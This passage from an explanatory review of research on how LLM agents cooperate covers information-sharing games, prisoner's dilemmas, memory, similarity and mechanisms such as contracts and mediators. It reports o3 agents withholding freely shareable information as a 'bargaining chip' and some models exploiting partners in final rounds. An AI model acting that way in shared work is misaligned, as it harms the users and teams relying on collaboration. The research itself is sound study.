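| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 45.4 | 95.1 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 65.9 | 67.9 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 60.1 | 44.6 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 77.0 | 11.0 | 30.1 | 14.4 |

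Yadav and colleagues measured capability by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The ratings had almost no relation to the number of tasks finished (r = 0.16, p = 0.71). But with only eight models, the data are compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, so more capable models could generally do better or generally do worse. Arena ratings also reflect which answers people like, which may have little to do with keeping track of dozens of requests.

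Comparisons between models from the same developer are more informative, and their results are mixed. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished more than twice as many tasks as the smaller Flash, but OpenAI's o3 finished a third as many as the weaker o3-mini. The gap between the two OpenAI models is much larger than the variation between runs. It also remained when Yadav and colleagues shortened the game to 10 rounds, lengthened it to 30 or doubled the group to 20 agents. These results show that a more capable model can do worse than a weaker one, but eight models are too few to show how often this happens.

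Reasoning training in general can't explain the results either. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 are both reasoning models, and GPT-4.1-mini, which did worst, is the only one of the eight that isn't a reasoning model and has no thinking mode.

All eight models date from 2025. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) found equally wide differences among newer models in a related test. Agents could save an intermediate result in a store that the prompt said was for their own convenience, but a partner could also read it. GPT-5-nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 saved the result in every trial, Claude Sonnet 5 in 9 of 50, and Gemini 3.7 Flash in none of 100. The agents did not know they had a partner, so this test measures a habit of saving work more than a willingness to help.

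### Unwilling or unable

A group may finish few tasks because its agents won't share information, or because they are bad at requesting pieces of information and submitting tasks. Yadav and colleagues tried to separate these causes by automating one side of the exchange at a time.

Yadav and colleagues treat the first test as a test of cooperation and the second as a test of competence. In every round of the first, software requests each missing piece from the agents that hold it, so the agents only decide whether to send what others need and when to submit their own tasks. In the second, software truthfully answers every request, so an agent only has to ask for the right pieces and submit.

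By these measures, o3 is competent but uncooperative. It reached 94.9% of the ceiling when software answered the requests, but only 15.2% when o3 agents had to answer them. Gemini 2.5 Pro did well on both tests. Its 99.1% with automatic requests suggests that it lost most of its output in the normal game by asking for too little or asking too late. GPT-4.1-mini did poorly on both, with 30.1% on the cooperation test and 14.4% on the competence test. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 86.4% on cooperation but 25.6% on competence, so it seems to have shared information readily but been bad at asking for it.

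### Why did o3-mini do worse with help?

The results for o3-mini don't fit this scheme. In the normal game it answered 94.6% of requests and finished 103 tasks per run. When software made the requests automatically, it finished 35, or 17.2% of the ceiling. If o3-mini was willing to share in the normal game, it is hard to see why automatic requests would make it unwilling.

Its share of requests answered fell to 76.5%. But the software repeated the requests every round, so agents that answered three quarters of them should soon have supplied most of what the others needed. The share of ready tasks that agents submitted also fell, from 95.4% to 60.7%. An agent that has all four pieces but doesn't submit the task gives up $10,000 for itself and for the group, so this part of the decline can't be a refusal to help.

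With automatic requests, GPT-5-mini answered a larger share of requests than before (65% against 45.4%) but finished only half as many tasks. It too submitted fewer of the tasks that were ready. GPT-4.1-mini answered 86.7% of the automatic requests but reached only 30.1% of the ceiling, because it submitted little more than half of its ready tasks. The test of cooperation therefore also measures whether an agent can handle other agents' requests without neglecting its own work.

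The test of competence has the opposite weakness, because it removes the work of replying. o3 submitted every ready task when replies were automatic, but fewer than half in the normal game. It may have been reluctant to share or coped badly with replying and submitting at once, and the two tests don't show which. Automating submissions as well as requests would test willingness much better, because agents would only have to decide whether to send information.

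In Yadav and colleagues' experiments, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro did only slightly worse when the group doubled to 20 agents, which is weak evidence that models can be overloaded in this way. The paper reports much larger drops in the share of ready tasks submitted, from 95.4% to 46.8% for o3-mini and from 99.8% to 73.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, all the figures for 20 agents equal the number of finished tasks divided by 400, which is a different measure. Calculated the same way, the figures for ten agents are 51.4% and 80.5%.

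The share of requests answered is also uncertain. An appendix table gives 70.5% instead of 94.6% for what appear to be the same o3-mini runs. If the lower figure is right, o3-mini was less helpful in the normal game than it seemed, which makes it even harder to attribute the drop in its output with automatic requests to a change in willingness.

Agents can also fail to share information without meaning to withhold it. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) tested 15 models on problems in which each agent had facts that the others lacked. Groups did much worse than a single agent that had all the facts. They could use a fact once an agent had disclosed it, but agents often didn't mention facts that only they knew. This failure should matter less in Yadav and colleagues' game, where a directory lists who holds each piece of information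 and agents explicitly request what they need.

Even allowing for these problems, the three OpenAI reasoning models answered the smallest shares of automatic requests (61.7% for o3, 65% for GPT-5-mini and 76.5% for o3-mini), compared with 87% to 96% for the other five models. This gap suggests some real reluctance or inattention, but much less than their output, at 15% to 19% of the ceiling, would imply.

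### Bargaining over something free

Each round, agents also had to write "private thoughts" explaining their strategy. Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these for phrases suggesting that an agent was deliberately withholding information, using it as leverage or putting its own tasks first. Such phrases appeared in 39.3% of o3's thoughts, 8.1% of GPT-5-mini's, and none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. One o3 agent wrote that a piece of information "will be a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro's agents more often planned to answer the others' requests first.

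Bargaining makes little sense here, because an agent loses nothing by sending information. If every agent waits for an offer before sending, all of them lose. Yadav and colleagues conclude that the models with poor cooperation scores deliberately withheld information. This is plausible for o3, but o3-mini's agents hardly ever described their behavior as strategic. They used such phrases in only 0.1% of their thoughts, even though those thoughts came from runs that averaged just 27 finished tasks.

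Some of o3's withholding may instead have come from a misunderstanding of the rules. One agent planned to wait for replies before sending anything "so I can retain what I need", although senders keep a copy of whatever they send. The sample prompt that Yadav and colleagues reproduce instructs agents to "transfer" information and doesn't mention the copy. Agents could have noticed that information they had sent was still on their own lists, but a clearer prompt might have led o3 to share more.

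The prompt sets the game in a company and lists every agent's revenue in dollars. Yadav and colleagues understate this when they call the talk of trading surprising because the game has no "market mechanics or financial framing". Agents must also write their private thoughts after their actions, so they may be justifying choices they have already made.

### A protocol, a bonus and hidden standings

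Yadav and colleagues tried three remedies. In the first, the explicit protocol, they told agents to request everything they needed, send information to anyone who had requested it and submit tasks as soon as they could. In the second, the sharing bonus, they paid the sender $1,000 for each piece of information, a tenth of the value of a task. In the third, they hid the list of everyone's revenue. The table shows the average number of tasks finished, out of a possible 204.

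| Model | No remedy | Explicit protocol | Sharing bonus | Hidden standings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 165 | 163 | 162 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 140 | 126 | 112 |
| o3-mini | 103 | 129 | 123 | 133 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 166 | 137 | 118 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79 | 157 | 137 | 117 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62 | 75 | 68 | 64 |
| o3 | 34 | 63 | 100 | 42 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 19 | 14 | 25 |

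The protocol doubled GPT-5-mini's output and raised o3's by 83%. GPT-5-mini had the highest score on Yadav and colleagues' test of competence, which doesn't fit their claim that the protocol mainly helps models that lack competence. GPT-4.1-mini had the lowest score, and it still finished only 19 tasks with the protocol. o3 didn't share more under the protocol. It answered 56.5% of requests, down from 60.1%, but submitted 73.3% of its ready tasks, up from 44.6%.

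DeepSeek-R1's 78% gain is probably overstated, because its score without any remedy looks unusually low. That score was 46% of the ceiling in the standard 20-round game, compared with 76% in 10-round games and 68% in 30-round games. A few bad runs could have lowered it and made every remedy look more effective than it was.

With the bonus, o3 finished almost three times as many tasks, more than with either of the other remedies. This is the best evidence that o3 had been reluctant to share information. But the percentage of requests it answered rose only from 60.1% to 68.6%, and much of the gain again came from submitting more of its ready tasks. It's also unclear whether the bonus worked by appealing to self-interest, since agents may have counted the extra $1,000 as part of the group revenue they were instructed to maximise.

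A developer can also reward sharing during training, so that agents need no bonus afterwards. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) rewarded models for giving or requesting information that helped teammates find the correct answer. All three models improved on all seven tasks, and agents shared more of their private information.

Hiding the standings had the least consistent effect. It raised o3-mini's output by 29% and more than doubled GPT-4.1-mini's, though GPT-4.1-mini still reached only 12% of the ceiling. Claude Sonnet 4 finished 15% fewer tasks, but its runs varied so much that this could be chance. Yadav and colleagues suggest that weaker cooperators stop competing when they can't compare themselves with others. But the change also removed public system messages and each agent's record of its earlier thoughts, so some models may have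 done better just because they had less to read.

*Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives cleaner evidence that information about other agents can harm cooperation. It tested groups of 9 to 25 agents from up to five model families, with and without labels showing each agent's family. With labels, agents preferred to deal with their own family, and the success rate in strictly cooperative tasks fell from 96% to 81%. Shuffled or arbitrary labels split the groups in the same way, so the agents were responding to the labels and not to real differences between the models.

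## The same model with more or less thinking

Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 are both reasoning models, but they behaved very differently in Yadav and colleagues' game. Switching thinking on and off within one model isolates its effect, because the training stays the same. Earlier tests of this kind gave mixed results. In Li and Shirado's one-shot games, thinking slightly reduced Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cooperation and eliminated Qwen3-30B's. In the repeated game with sanctions, however, o3-mini contributed more at higher reasoning effort.

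A model with thinking turned off may still reason in its visible answer, so the experiment may compare more reasoning with less, rather than reasoning with none. If cooperation changes, the cause could be better arithmetic, a closer reading of the rules or a different interpretation of the model's goal. An experimenter also has to vary the game to separate these causes.

### Three pairs of models in ten games

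*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tests 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Ten of the games measure cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three public goods games and a commons game. Most games last ten rounds, and the prompt gives this number from the start, so selfish players who expect each other to be selfish should defect throughout. The options are labelled with neutral letters and appear in random order, which avoids the possible bias towards Option A in Li and Shirado's games.

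The smaller models played each other, copies of themselves and simple programs such as tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move. The table shows the percentage of cooperative choices for three pairs of models, overall and after each kind of move by the partner.

| Models compared | All rounds | After partner cooperated | After partner defected |
|---|---|---|---|
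| Claude Haiku 4.5, thinking off → on | 39.8 → 39.3 | 68.5 → 67.9 | 5.1 → 3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off → on | 28.5 → 26.5 | 54.0 → 50.1 | 11.1 → 6.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 31.0 → 36.6 | 54.8 → 50.7 | 8.8 → 22.8 |

The overall differences for Claude and Gemini are small enough to be due to chance. But Gemini became less forgiving with thinking on, cooperating after 6.6% of defections instead of 11.1%.

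Thinking had a more consistent effect on what Affonso calls strategic depth, which rose in all three pairs. The score draws on two kinds of game. In a beauty contest, players choose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to a fraction of the average, such as two thirds, wins. In a centipede game, two players take turns deciding whether to end the game with a slightly larger payoff or pass and let it continue. A selfish player who reasons backwards from the last move will end the game at once, although both players would gain from passing for a while. The score therefore counts some refusals to cooperate as depth. But with thinking on, Claude Haiku showed greater depth and cooperated no less in the ten cooperation games.

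The effects may also be small because the two settings differed little. Even with thinking off, models usually wrote some visible reasoning along with their choice, and Affonso collected such text from all 25 models.

### Why DeepSeek-R1 cooperated more this time

DeepSeek-V3 rarely cooperated in Li and Shirado's one-shot dilemmas, and R1 never did. In Affonso's games, R1 cooperated more than V3. DeepSeek trained the two models differently, so thinking isn't the only difference between them. But the training can't explain why the results conflict, because both experiments compared the same two models.

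The models' responses to their partners' moves may explain this. R1 cooperated slightly less often than V3 after a partner cooperated, but more than twice as often after a partner defected. If R1 had responded to defections as V3 did, it would have cooperated in roughly 31% of rounds, almost exactly V3's rate. The whole difference thus comes from rounds that follow a defection, which a one-shot game doesn't have.

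R1 may just have played less consistently than V3, rather than being deliberately forgiving. Its choices depended less on what the partner had just done, and its cooperation rate stayed fairly flat through all ten rounds, including the last, when a player would have no reason to try to win back a partner's trust.

Other differences could also have contributed. Li and Shirado's models knew nothing about their partner, while some of Affonso's partners were programs that always cooperated. The rates in the table also pool ten games, and in some of them it is unclear what counts as cooperation. In the harshest prisoner's dilemma, for example, players who both cooperate get 3 points each, but a lone defector gets 7 and its partner 0. Players who take turns defecting average 3.5 points, so they would do better than a pair that always cooperates, yet their cooperation rate would be only 50%. Comparing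 V3 and R1 in the first round of a standard prisoner's dilemma would show whether the two experiments conflict.

### Developers and generations

The differences between thinking modes are tiny compared with those between models. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, while scores for competition and coordination varied much less. The four larger Claude models were all between 69% and 71.5%. Among OpenAI's "mini" models, the rate fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 28.5% for 2.5 and 56.8% for 3.

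Affonso concludes that cooperation depends more on the developer than on a model's size, reasoning ability or generation, but supports this with averages and ranges for each developer, which don't measure how much each factor matters. The trends are also less regular with larger models included. GPT-5.4's cooperation rate was 48.4%, close to that of the old GPT-4o Mini, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 35.7%, well below its predecessor's 56.2%. A newer model from the same developer may cooperate much more or much less than the one it replaces.

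The gap between large and small Claude models is probably smaller than it looks. The nine largest models in the study played only against programs, and only once in each combination. Opus 4.6's partners cooperated in 72% of the rounds it responded to, compared with 50% for Haiku's. Based on its response rates, Haiku would have cooperated about 51% of the time instead of 40% if its partners had been as cooperative as Opus's. This estimate is rough because partners such as tit-for-tat also respond to the model.

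The cooperative models played the last round differently. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 56.9% of final rounds, when its partner could no longer respond. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54.1% of ninth rounds and in none of the tenth. GPT-4.1, which has no thinking mode, showed almost the same drop, so a model can exploit the last round without long deliberation. Against a partner that responds to each move with the same move, cooperating until the last round and then defecting earns the most. Affonso suggests that Claude treats cooperation as valuable in itself, but acknowledges that the model may not have reasoned backward from the last round.

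### How much of the past an agent remembers

Affonso's agents saw the full record of their game, which lasted at most ten rounds in the prisoner's dilemma. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran games of up to 500 rounds and varied how many past rounds the prompt listed, from none to 80. Two or three copies of one model played a prisoner's dilemma, a traveler's dilemma, a public goods game or a trust game. The researchers told them in the prompt to maximise their long-run payoff and said there was a 99% chance of another round after each one, so selfish players could sustain cooperation if they remembered each other's moves.

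Liu and colleagues prompted each of seven open-weight models in two ways, asking either for up to 500 words of reasoning before the decision or for the decision alone. This changes the instructions rather than a thinking mode, but it also keeps the model fixed. The table averages the percentage of cooperative choices over the four games and separates OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models, which are reasoning models, from the other five.

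| Rounds remembered | Five ordinary models, reasoning | Five ordinary models, no reasoning | Two GPT-OSS models, reasoning | Two GPT-OSS models, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 | 59 | 15 | 32 |
| 2 | 80 | 76 | 71 | 74 |
| 80 | 62 | 75 | 19 | 25 |

When agents had no memory, reasoning sharply reduced cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, the average cooperation rate across all seven models was 97% without reasoning and 43% with it. Agents without memory are in effect playing a series of one-shot games, so this result agrees with Li and Shirado's finding that step-by-step reasoning made GPT-4o less cooperative.

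The result reversed when the models could remember just one previous round. With reasoning, all seven then cooperated in at least 99% of their prisoner's dilemma choices, and Gemma-3-12B rose from 2.7% to 100%. Its payoffs show that it cooperated even in the opening round, before it had anything to remember, so learning that past moves would be visible seems to have changed its choice. This suggests that Li and Shirado's results depended heavily on their games having only one round.

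Longer memories undid much of this gain. As memory grew from 2 to 80 rounds, cooperation among the five ordinary models fell from 80% to 62% with reasoning but hardly changed without it. Cooperation by the GPT-OSS models fell steeply under both prompts. They may have kept reasoning privately when the prompt asked only for a decision, in which case their "no reasoning" results don't show how they behave without reasoning.

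Liu and colleagues' explanation is that a long record keeps old defections in view. An agent that can see only two rounds soon stops seeing a defection and may try cooperating again, while one that sees 80 can keep treating the other player as untrustworthy. Written reasoning often lists the past defections, which makes retaliation easier to justify. To test whether the record's content mattered, and not just its length, Liu and colleagues replaced 78 of the 80 listed rounds in the trust game with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested.

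They also paired agents that remembered different numbers of rounds. In the trust game, a Llama-4-Scout agent that remembered two rounds cooperated 32.3% of the time, while its partner, the same model with a memory of 80 rounds, cooperated only 4.2% of the time. Four other models showed similar gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. The agents with shorter memories cooperated more, but they were still exposed to partners that remembered old defections.

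The effect of reasoning varied widely between models and games, which the averages don't show. With 80 rounds of memory, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in 100% of trust game choices without reasoning and 6.9% with it, but in the other three games it always cooperated, with or without reasoning. Gemma-3-12B contributed 53% of the time in the public goods game with reasoning and never without it. Liu and colleagues emphasise the game in which reasoning reduced each model's cooperation most, which makes the effect look more general than it was. They also describe cooperation as declining with memory in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, but one of these is Mistral-7B in the trust game, where it fell only from 37.8% to 34.8%.

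Models that didn't reason often made the same choice at almost every memory length, which looks more like habit than following a norm. Gemma contributed nothing to the common pot at every memory length except three rounds, where it contributed 79% of the time. Several other no-reasoning results at three rounds also look much closer to the results with reasoning, so Liu and colleagues may have mixed up the prompts at that length.

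Reasoning does not always make long memories harmful. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about the future from the public goods game. With 80 rounds of memory, the model's cooperation rose from 50.3% to 99.9% in that game and from 34.8% to 100% in the trust game, which was not in the training examples. But 98% of the examples ended in a decision to cooperate, so the training may have taught the model to cooperate regardless of its reasoning. A model that always contributed, even to a group of free-riders, would have got the same scores.

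### When cooperation is also the selfish choice

In a prisoner's dilemma, it's hard to tell whether a model cooperates out of goodwill or because it has misread the payoffs. The harmony game is one way to find out, because cooperating earns a player more whatever the other player does. Selfish and generous players should both cooperate, so a model that defects has either misunderstood the game or responded to something else in the prompt.

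de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, used this game to compare three older models, Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, with three reasoning models, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2. The reasoning models cooperated almost uniformly, while the older ones didn't do so reliably. This is an improvement in understanding, and it need not involve any greater concern for the other player. It also casts doubt on some of the older models' cooperation in real dilemmas, where they may not have seen what they were giving up.

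The main experiment was a prisoner's dilemma of 20 rounds against a scripted partner. Before the first round, the model was told that the partner had a reputation for being cooperative, a reputation for being competitive, or no known reputation. The partner followed one of two strategies. A generous partner always rewarded cooperation and was lenient about defection, while an extortionate one cooperated just often enough to keep the model cooperating and exploited it the rest of the time. After every round, the model also received a picture of the partner's face, which might show joy after mutual cooperation or after exploiting the model.

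The older models responded to all three signals. On average, they cooperated 58.5% of the time with partners of good reputation and 33.4% with those of bad reputation. They cooperated with generous partners in 74.4% of rounds, far more often than with extortionate ones. Faces had less effect. The models cooperated 54.6% of the time when the face suggested a cooperative partner and 43.6% when it suggested a competitive one. GPT-4o cooperated in only 42.9% of rounds overall, although it had almost always cooperated in Li and Shirado's one-shot version. Evidently, it was generous by default only until it met an exploitative partner.

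The reasoning models relied more heavily on the partner's strategy and reputation, and faces influenced them only in some conditions. Reasoning therefore seems to have made models more selective about the signals they respond to. But in the last round, when a partner can no longer retaliate, some reasoning models kept cooperating and others systematically defected, as in Affonso's games.

This comparison is between model generations, so it can't show that thinking caused the changes. De Melo and colleagues point out that the newer models also differ in size, training data and safety training. Researchers also disagree about which models count as reasoning models. Affonso's list of three leaves out Gemini 3, which de Melo and colleagues classify as a reasoning model.

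### Partners who are told that they are alike

An agent that expects no second round may have another reason to cooperate if its partner reasons exactly as it does. Two identical programs facing the same prisoner's dilemma may be bound to make the same choice. Each can then expect mutual cooperation if it cooperates and mutual defection if it defects, and mutual cooperation is better for both.

Philosophers disagree about whether this is a good argument. Evidential decision theorists accept it, because an agent's own choice is evidence of what its partner will choose. Causal decision theorists reject it, because the agent's choice doesn't affect the partner's, and defecting is better whatever the partner does. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond to the argument by telling them how similar their partner was, on a scale from 0%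 to 100%.

When the prompt didn't mention similarity, all of the nine models except GPT-4o defected essentially every time in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. When the prompt included a score for how similar the partner was, six of the nine always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, including 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at a score of 80%, in 70% of trials, but never cooperated at 100%. Kundu and colleagues collected only ten answers for each score, so the exact scores at which models switched are uncertain.

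They describe the six models' reasoning with a simple rule. Suppose an agent considers changing its strategy, and b is the probability that its partner makes the same change. In Liu and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays each player 200 points and mutual defection 100, while a lone cooperator gets nothing. If both players are planning to defect, an agent that switches to cooperation can expect

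b × 200 + (1 − b) × 0

When b is above one half, this is more than the 100 points from mutual defection. At b = 0, the agent treats its partner's choice as independent, and the rule leads to an ordinary Nash equilibrium. At b = 1, it picks the action that is best if both players take it.

Higher reasoning effort brought the models' choices closer to this rule. An agent that applies the rule more consistently will cooperate less with a dissimilar partner and more with a similar one, so extra thinking can raise or lower cooperation. The models' written reasoning shows that they cooperated mostly out of self-interest. Maximising their own payoff was important to every model, and concern for the group's welfare was almost absent. Kundu and colleagues also cite tests by Anthropic in which more capable models were more favourable to evidential decision theory. If that trend continues, more capable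 agents may cooperate more readily with copies of themselves, though not necessarily with anyone else.

Similarity was much less effective in a public goods game with more than two players. Part of the reason is arithmetic. Under the same rule, contributing to the pot pays only if

b > (N / α − 1) / (N − 1)

where N is the number of players and α the multiplier. With a multiplier of 1.5, b must be above 33% for two players, 50% for three and 56% for four. Each contributor gets back a smaller part of its own tokens as the group grows, so it has to count on more of the others making the same choice.

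The rule's guarantee of a good outcome also weakens as the group grows. Kundu and colleagues prove a limit on how far each agent's payoff can fall below the best available if everyone acts alike, provided the agents follow the rule. The shortfall is at most 1 − b^(N−1) times the difference between the game's highest and lowest payoffs, where b is the similarity between agents and N is the number of players. At 90% similarity, that is 10% of the difference for two players and 27% for four. This limit doesn't predict how a particular model will behave.

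Some models also cooperated when the rule didn't justify it. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 27B sometimes cooperated when the prompt said only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Gemini and Claude responded to scores that were random noise. Some models cooperated much less when the prompt described the same relationship in terms of differences. Calculation alone would not produce these responses, so the mere suggestion of being alike appears to have made some models more willing to cooperate. A partner that falsely claimed to be similar might be able to exploit this.

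## Contracts, mediators, repetition and reputation

Telling agents how alike they are leaves the payoffs of a game unchanged. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde and colleagues instead changed the game by adding "cooperation mechanisms", such as enforceable contracts, that can give selfish players a reason to cooperate. Without a mechanism, recent models almost always defected, with or without reasoning. With contracts, the same models achieved 80% of the gain that full cooperation would have brought, but with a record of each player's past behaviour they achieved less than a third.

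### Six players told to maximise their own points

Tewolde and colleagues used four social dilemmas, including the small traveler's dilemma described earlier and a public goods game in which three players share a pot multiplied by 1.5. In their prisoner's dilemma, two players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0.

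In the trust game, an investor decides whether to entrust another $4 to a business partner who already holds $1 of the investor's money. The partner's business quadruples whatever money the partner holds. Without knowing the investor's choice, the partner decides whether to share the proceeds equally. Sharing always costs the partner money, so a selfish partner keeps everything, and an investor who foresees this keeps the $4.

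The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 at low reasoning settings, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and a non-reasoning version of Qwen3-30B. Tewolde and colleagues count the two Gemini settings as separate models. They asked every model to think step by step in its answer except Gemini without reasoning, which had to give only its decision. The models played in every possible combination, including against copies of themselves.

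In single rounds without a mechanism, the recent models defected in all four games, in most cases 100% of the time. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the games and about 20% of the time in the public goods game. Together, the six models achieved 7% of the possible gain from cooperation, which is roughly what one model that cooperates half the time and five that always defect would produce.

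This complicates the earlier finding that reasoning models free-ride more than ordinary ones. Gemini defected without writing any reasoning, and so did Qwen, which is not a reasoning model. Switching off a recent model's thinking evidently does not make it cooperative. But reasoning training could still be a cause, because Gemini has had that training even when its thinking is off. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train all their models, including those they don't sell as reasoning models, on written reasoning produced by other models. If so, the effect of reasoning training may have spread to ordinary models.

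The instructions limit what the baseline can show. Tewolde and colleagues told each model to maximise its total points, and a player with that objective should defect in a single prisoner's dilemma. Neither Li and Shirado nor Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave their models such a goal. The newer models may simply have followed the instruction and solved the game correctly, and they might behave differently without that goal.

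GPT-4o's cooperation is weak evidence of generosity for the same reason. It sometimes worked out which action was best for itself and then chose partly at random to "stay unpredictable".

Small changes to the prompt can also shift the baseline, as the unavailable similarity score did for Gemini in Kundu and colleagues' experiment. In *SODE* (2026), a study of how agents respond to each other's reputations, reasoning models cooperated in 60% of episodes without reputation information, compared with 20% for ordinary models. This reverses the earlier pattern, so one-shot defection is not a fixed trait of reasoning models.

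### How each mechanism changes the prisoner's dilemma

With repetition, the same two players meet again and see what both did in the last three rounds. Tewolde and colleagues told the players that each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another. Against a partner that follows the grim strategy, a player that always cooperates can expect a total of 2 / (1 − 0.8) = 10 points. A player that defects from the start gets 3 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 3 + 0.8 / (1 − 0.8) = 7. Always cooperating earns at least as much as defecting whenever the chance of another round is at least one half.

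The prompts described a chance that the game would continue after each round, but the software always ran 15 rounds. It gave later rounds less weight in the average, which matches the described game without adding random variation in length.

With reputation, each player gets a new, randomly chosen partner every round, so it can't reward a partner who helped it or punish one who harmed it. But it sees how its current partner behaved towards others. If players refuse to cooperate with those who have defected, a player that defects in one round will lose the cooperation of its next partners.

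In a player's own record, punishing a defector looks just like free-riding. Suppose Ann defects against Bob because Bob defected against somebody else. A player who sees only Ann's record can't tell that Bob deserved it. Tewolde and colleagues therefore tested two versions of the record. The simple one shows the partner's own recent rounds, and the extended one adds the earlier rounds of the players whom that partner met, and of the players whom they met in turn. With the extended record, players can apply the rule that defecting damages a player's standing only if its partner was in good standing.

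A mediator is a program that plays on behalf of anyone who delegates the decision to it. Its plan depends only on how many players delegate, and everyone knows the plan in advance. In the prisoner's dilemma, a good mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate and defects if only one does. If the other player delegates, a player gets 2 points by delegating too, but at most 1 by choosing its own move, because the mediator defects against it. If the other player doesn't delegate, delegating has the same result as defecting, so a player never does worse by delegating.

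A contract adds payments between the players that depend on their actions. Suppose anyone who defects must pay the other player 2 points. A lone defector then gets 1 point instead of 3, and its partner gets 2 instead of 0. If both defect, the payments cancel out and each gets 1. A player now gets 2 points by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. The contract takes effect only if everyone signs it, and since the software collects the payments, nobody who signs can avoid paying.

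The agents designed the mediators and contracts themselves. Each agent proposed a design, all of them voted for the designs they approved of, and the software picked one of the most popular. Each agent then decided whether to delegate to the mediator or sign the contract. Tewolde and colleagues left out conversation as a mechanism because unenforceable promises don't change the payoffs.

### Cooperation is possible but not guaranteed

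Tewolde and colleagues prove a theorem that covers all four mechanisms. If an outcome of a game would leave every player better off than a Nash equilibrium such as universal defection, then under each mechanism selfish players can reach that outcome's payoffs in an equilibrium. For repetition and reputation, this holds only if another round is likely enough.

The proof uses a strong kind of equilibrium, in which players would still want to carry out their threats if another player defected anyway. For reputation, the proof requires the extended record. With the simple record, or with records that go back only a few rounds, Tewolde and colleagues prove only that an ordinary Nash equilibrium exists, in which a threat can deter defection even if a selfish player would rather not carry it out. The records in the experiment went back three rounds, so the stronger result covers mediators and contracts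 as tested, but not repetition or reputation.

Universal defection also remains an equilibrium under every mechanism. If all the other players always defect and reject every contract, a player gains nothing by acting differently alone. As with the folk theorem, selfish players still have to reach the better equilibrium, and how well language models do this is an empirical question.

### How much of the gain each mechanism achieved

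The table shows what percentage of the possible gain the six models achieved on average. A score of 0 means they earned as much as if everyone had defected, and 100 means as much as if everyone had cooperated.

| Mechanism | All four games | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 10 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Reputation, extended record | 23 | 36 | 10 | 2 | 43 |
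| Reputation, simple record | 32 | 41 | 17 | 4 | 67 |
| Repetition | 59 | 77 | 33 | 36 | 89 |
| Mediator | 70 | 83 | 47 | 67 | 81 |
| Contract | 80 | 84 | 88 | 71 | 78 |

The mechanisms rank differently in different games. Repetition worked best in the trust game. Contracts did better than mediators overall, but almost entirely because of the public goods game. In the other three games, contracts and mediators were within about four points of each other.

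With three players, a mediator works only if everyone delegates to it, and GPT-4o and Qwen often didn't. The models' proposed mediators were also more likely to be badly designed in the public goods game than in the prisoner's dilemma. By contrast, 94% of the contracts proposed for the public goods game would have made contributing at least as profitable as free-riding, whatever the other players did. One good proposal is enough if the group's members recognise it, and in most games at least one proposal won everyone's approval 70% to 90% of the time.

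Contracts were not always easy to use, however. In the trust game, only 50% to 67% of the contracts most models proposed made cooperation stable. Tewolde and colleagues also tested a stag hunt, in which cooperating is the best choice for a player that expects its partner to cooperate. The other mechanisms solved this easier problem for GPT-4o and Qwen, but contracts did not. The extra stages involved in contracting may have led the weaker models to make mistakes.

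Each match-up had only three repetitions. Although the experiments included more than 50,000 decisions in total, Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge that the results of a single match-up may not be statistically significant. The averages for each game are more reliable, since even a two-player game has 36 match-ups. But the overall ranking is based on four games in which the mechanisms performed very differently, so a different set of games could easily change the order of the top three.

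### What happens when successful models spread

So far, each of the six models made up an equal share of the population. In practice, users may switch to whichever model earns the most. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this with replicator dynamics, a method from evolutionary game theory in which strategies that earn more become more common. At each step, they calculated how much each model would earn against the current population and updated its share:

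new share = (old share × e^(0.1 × payoff)) / (sum of the same product over all models)

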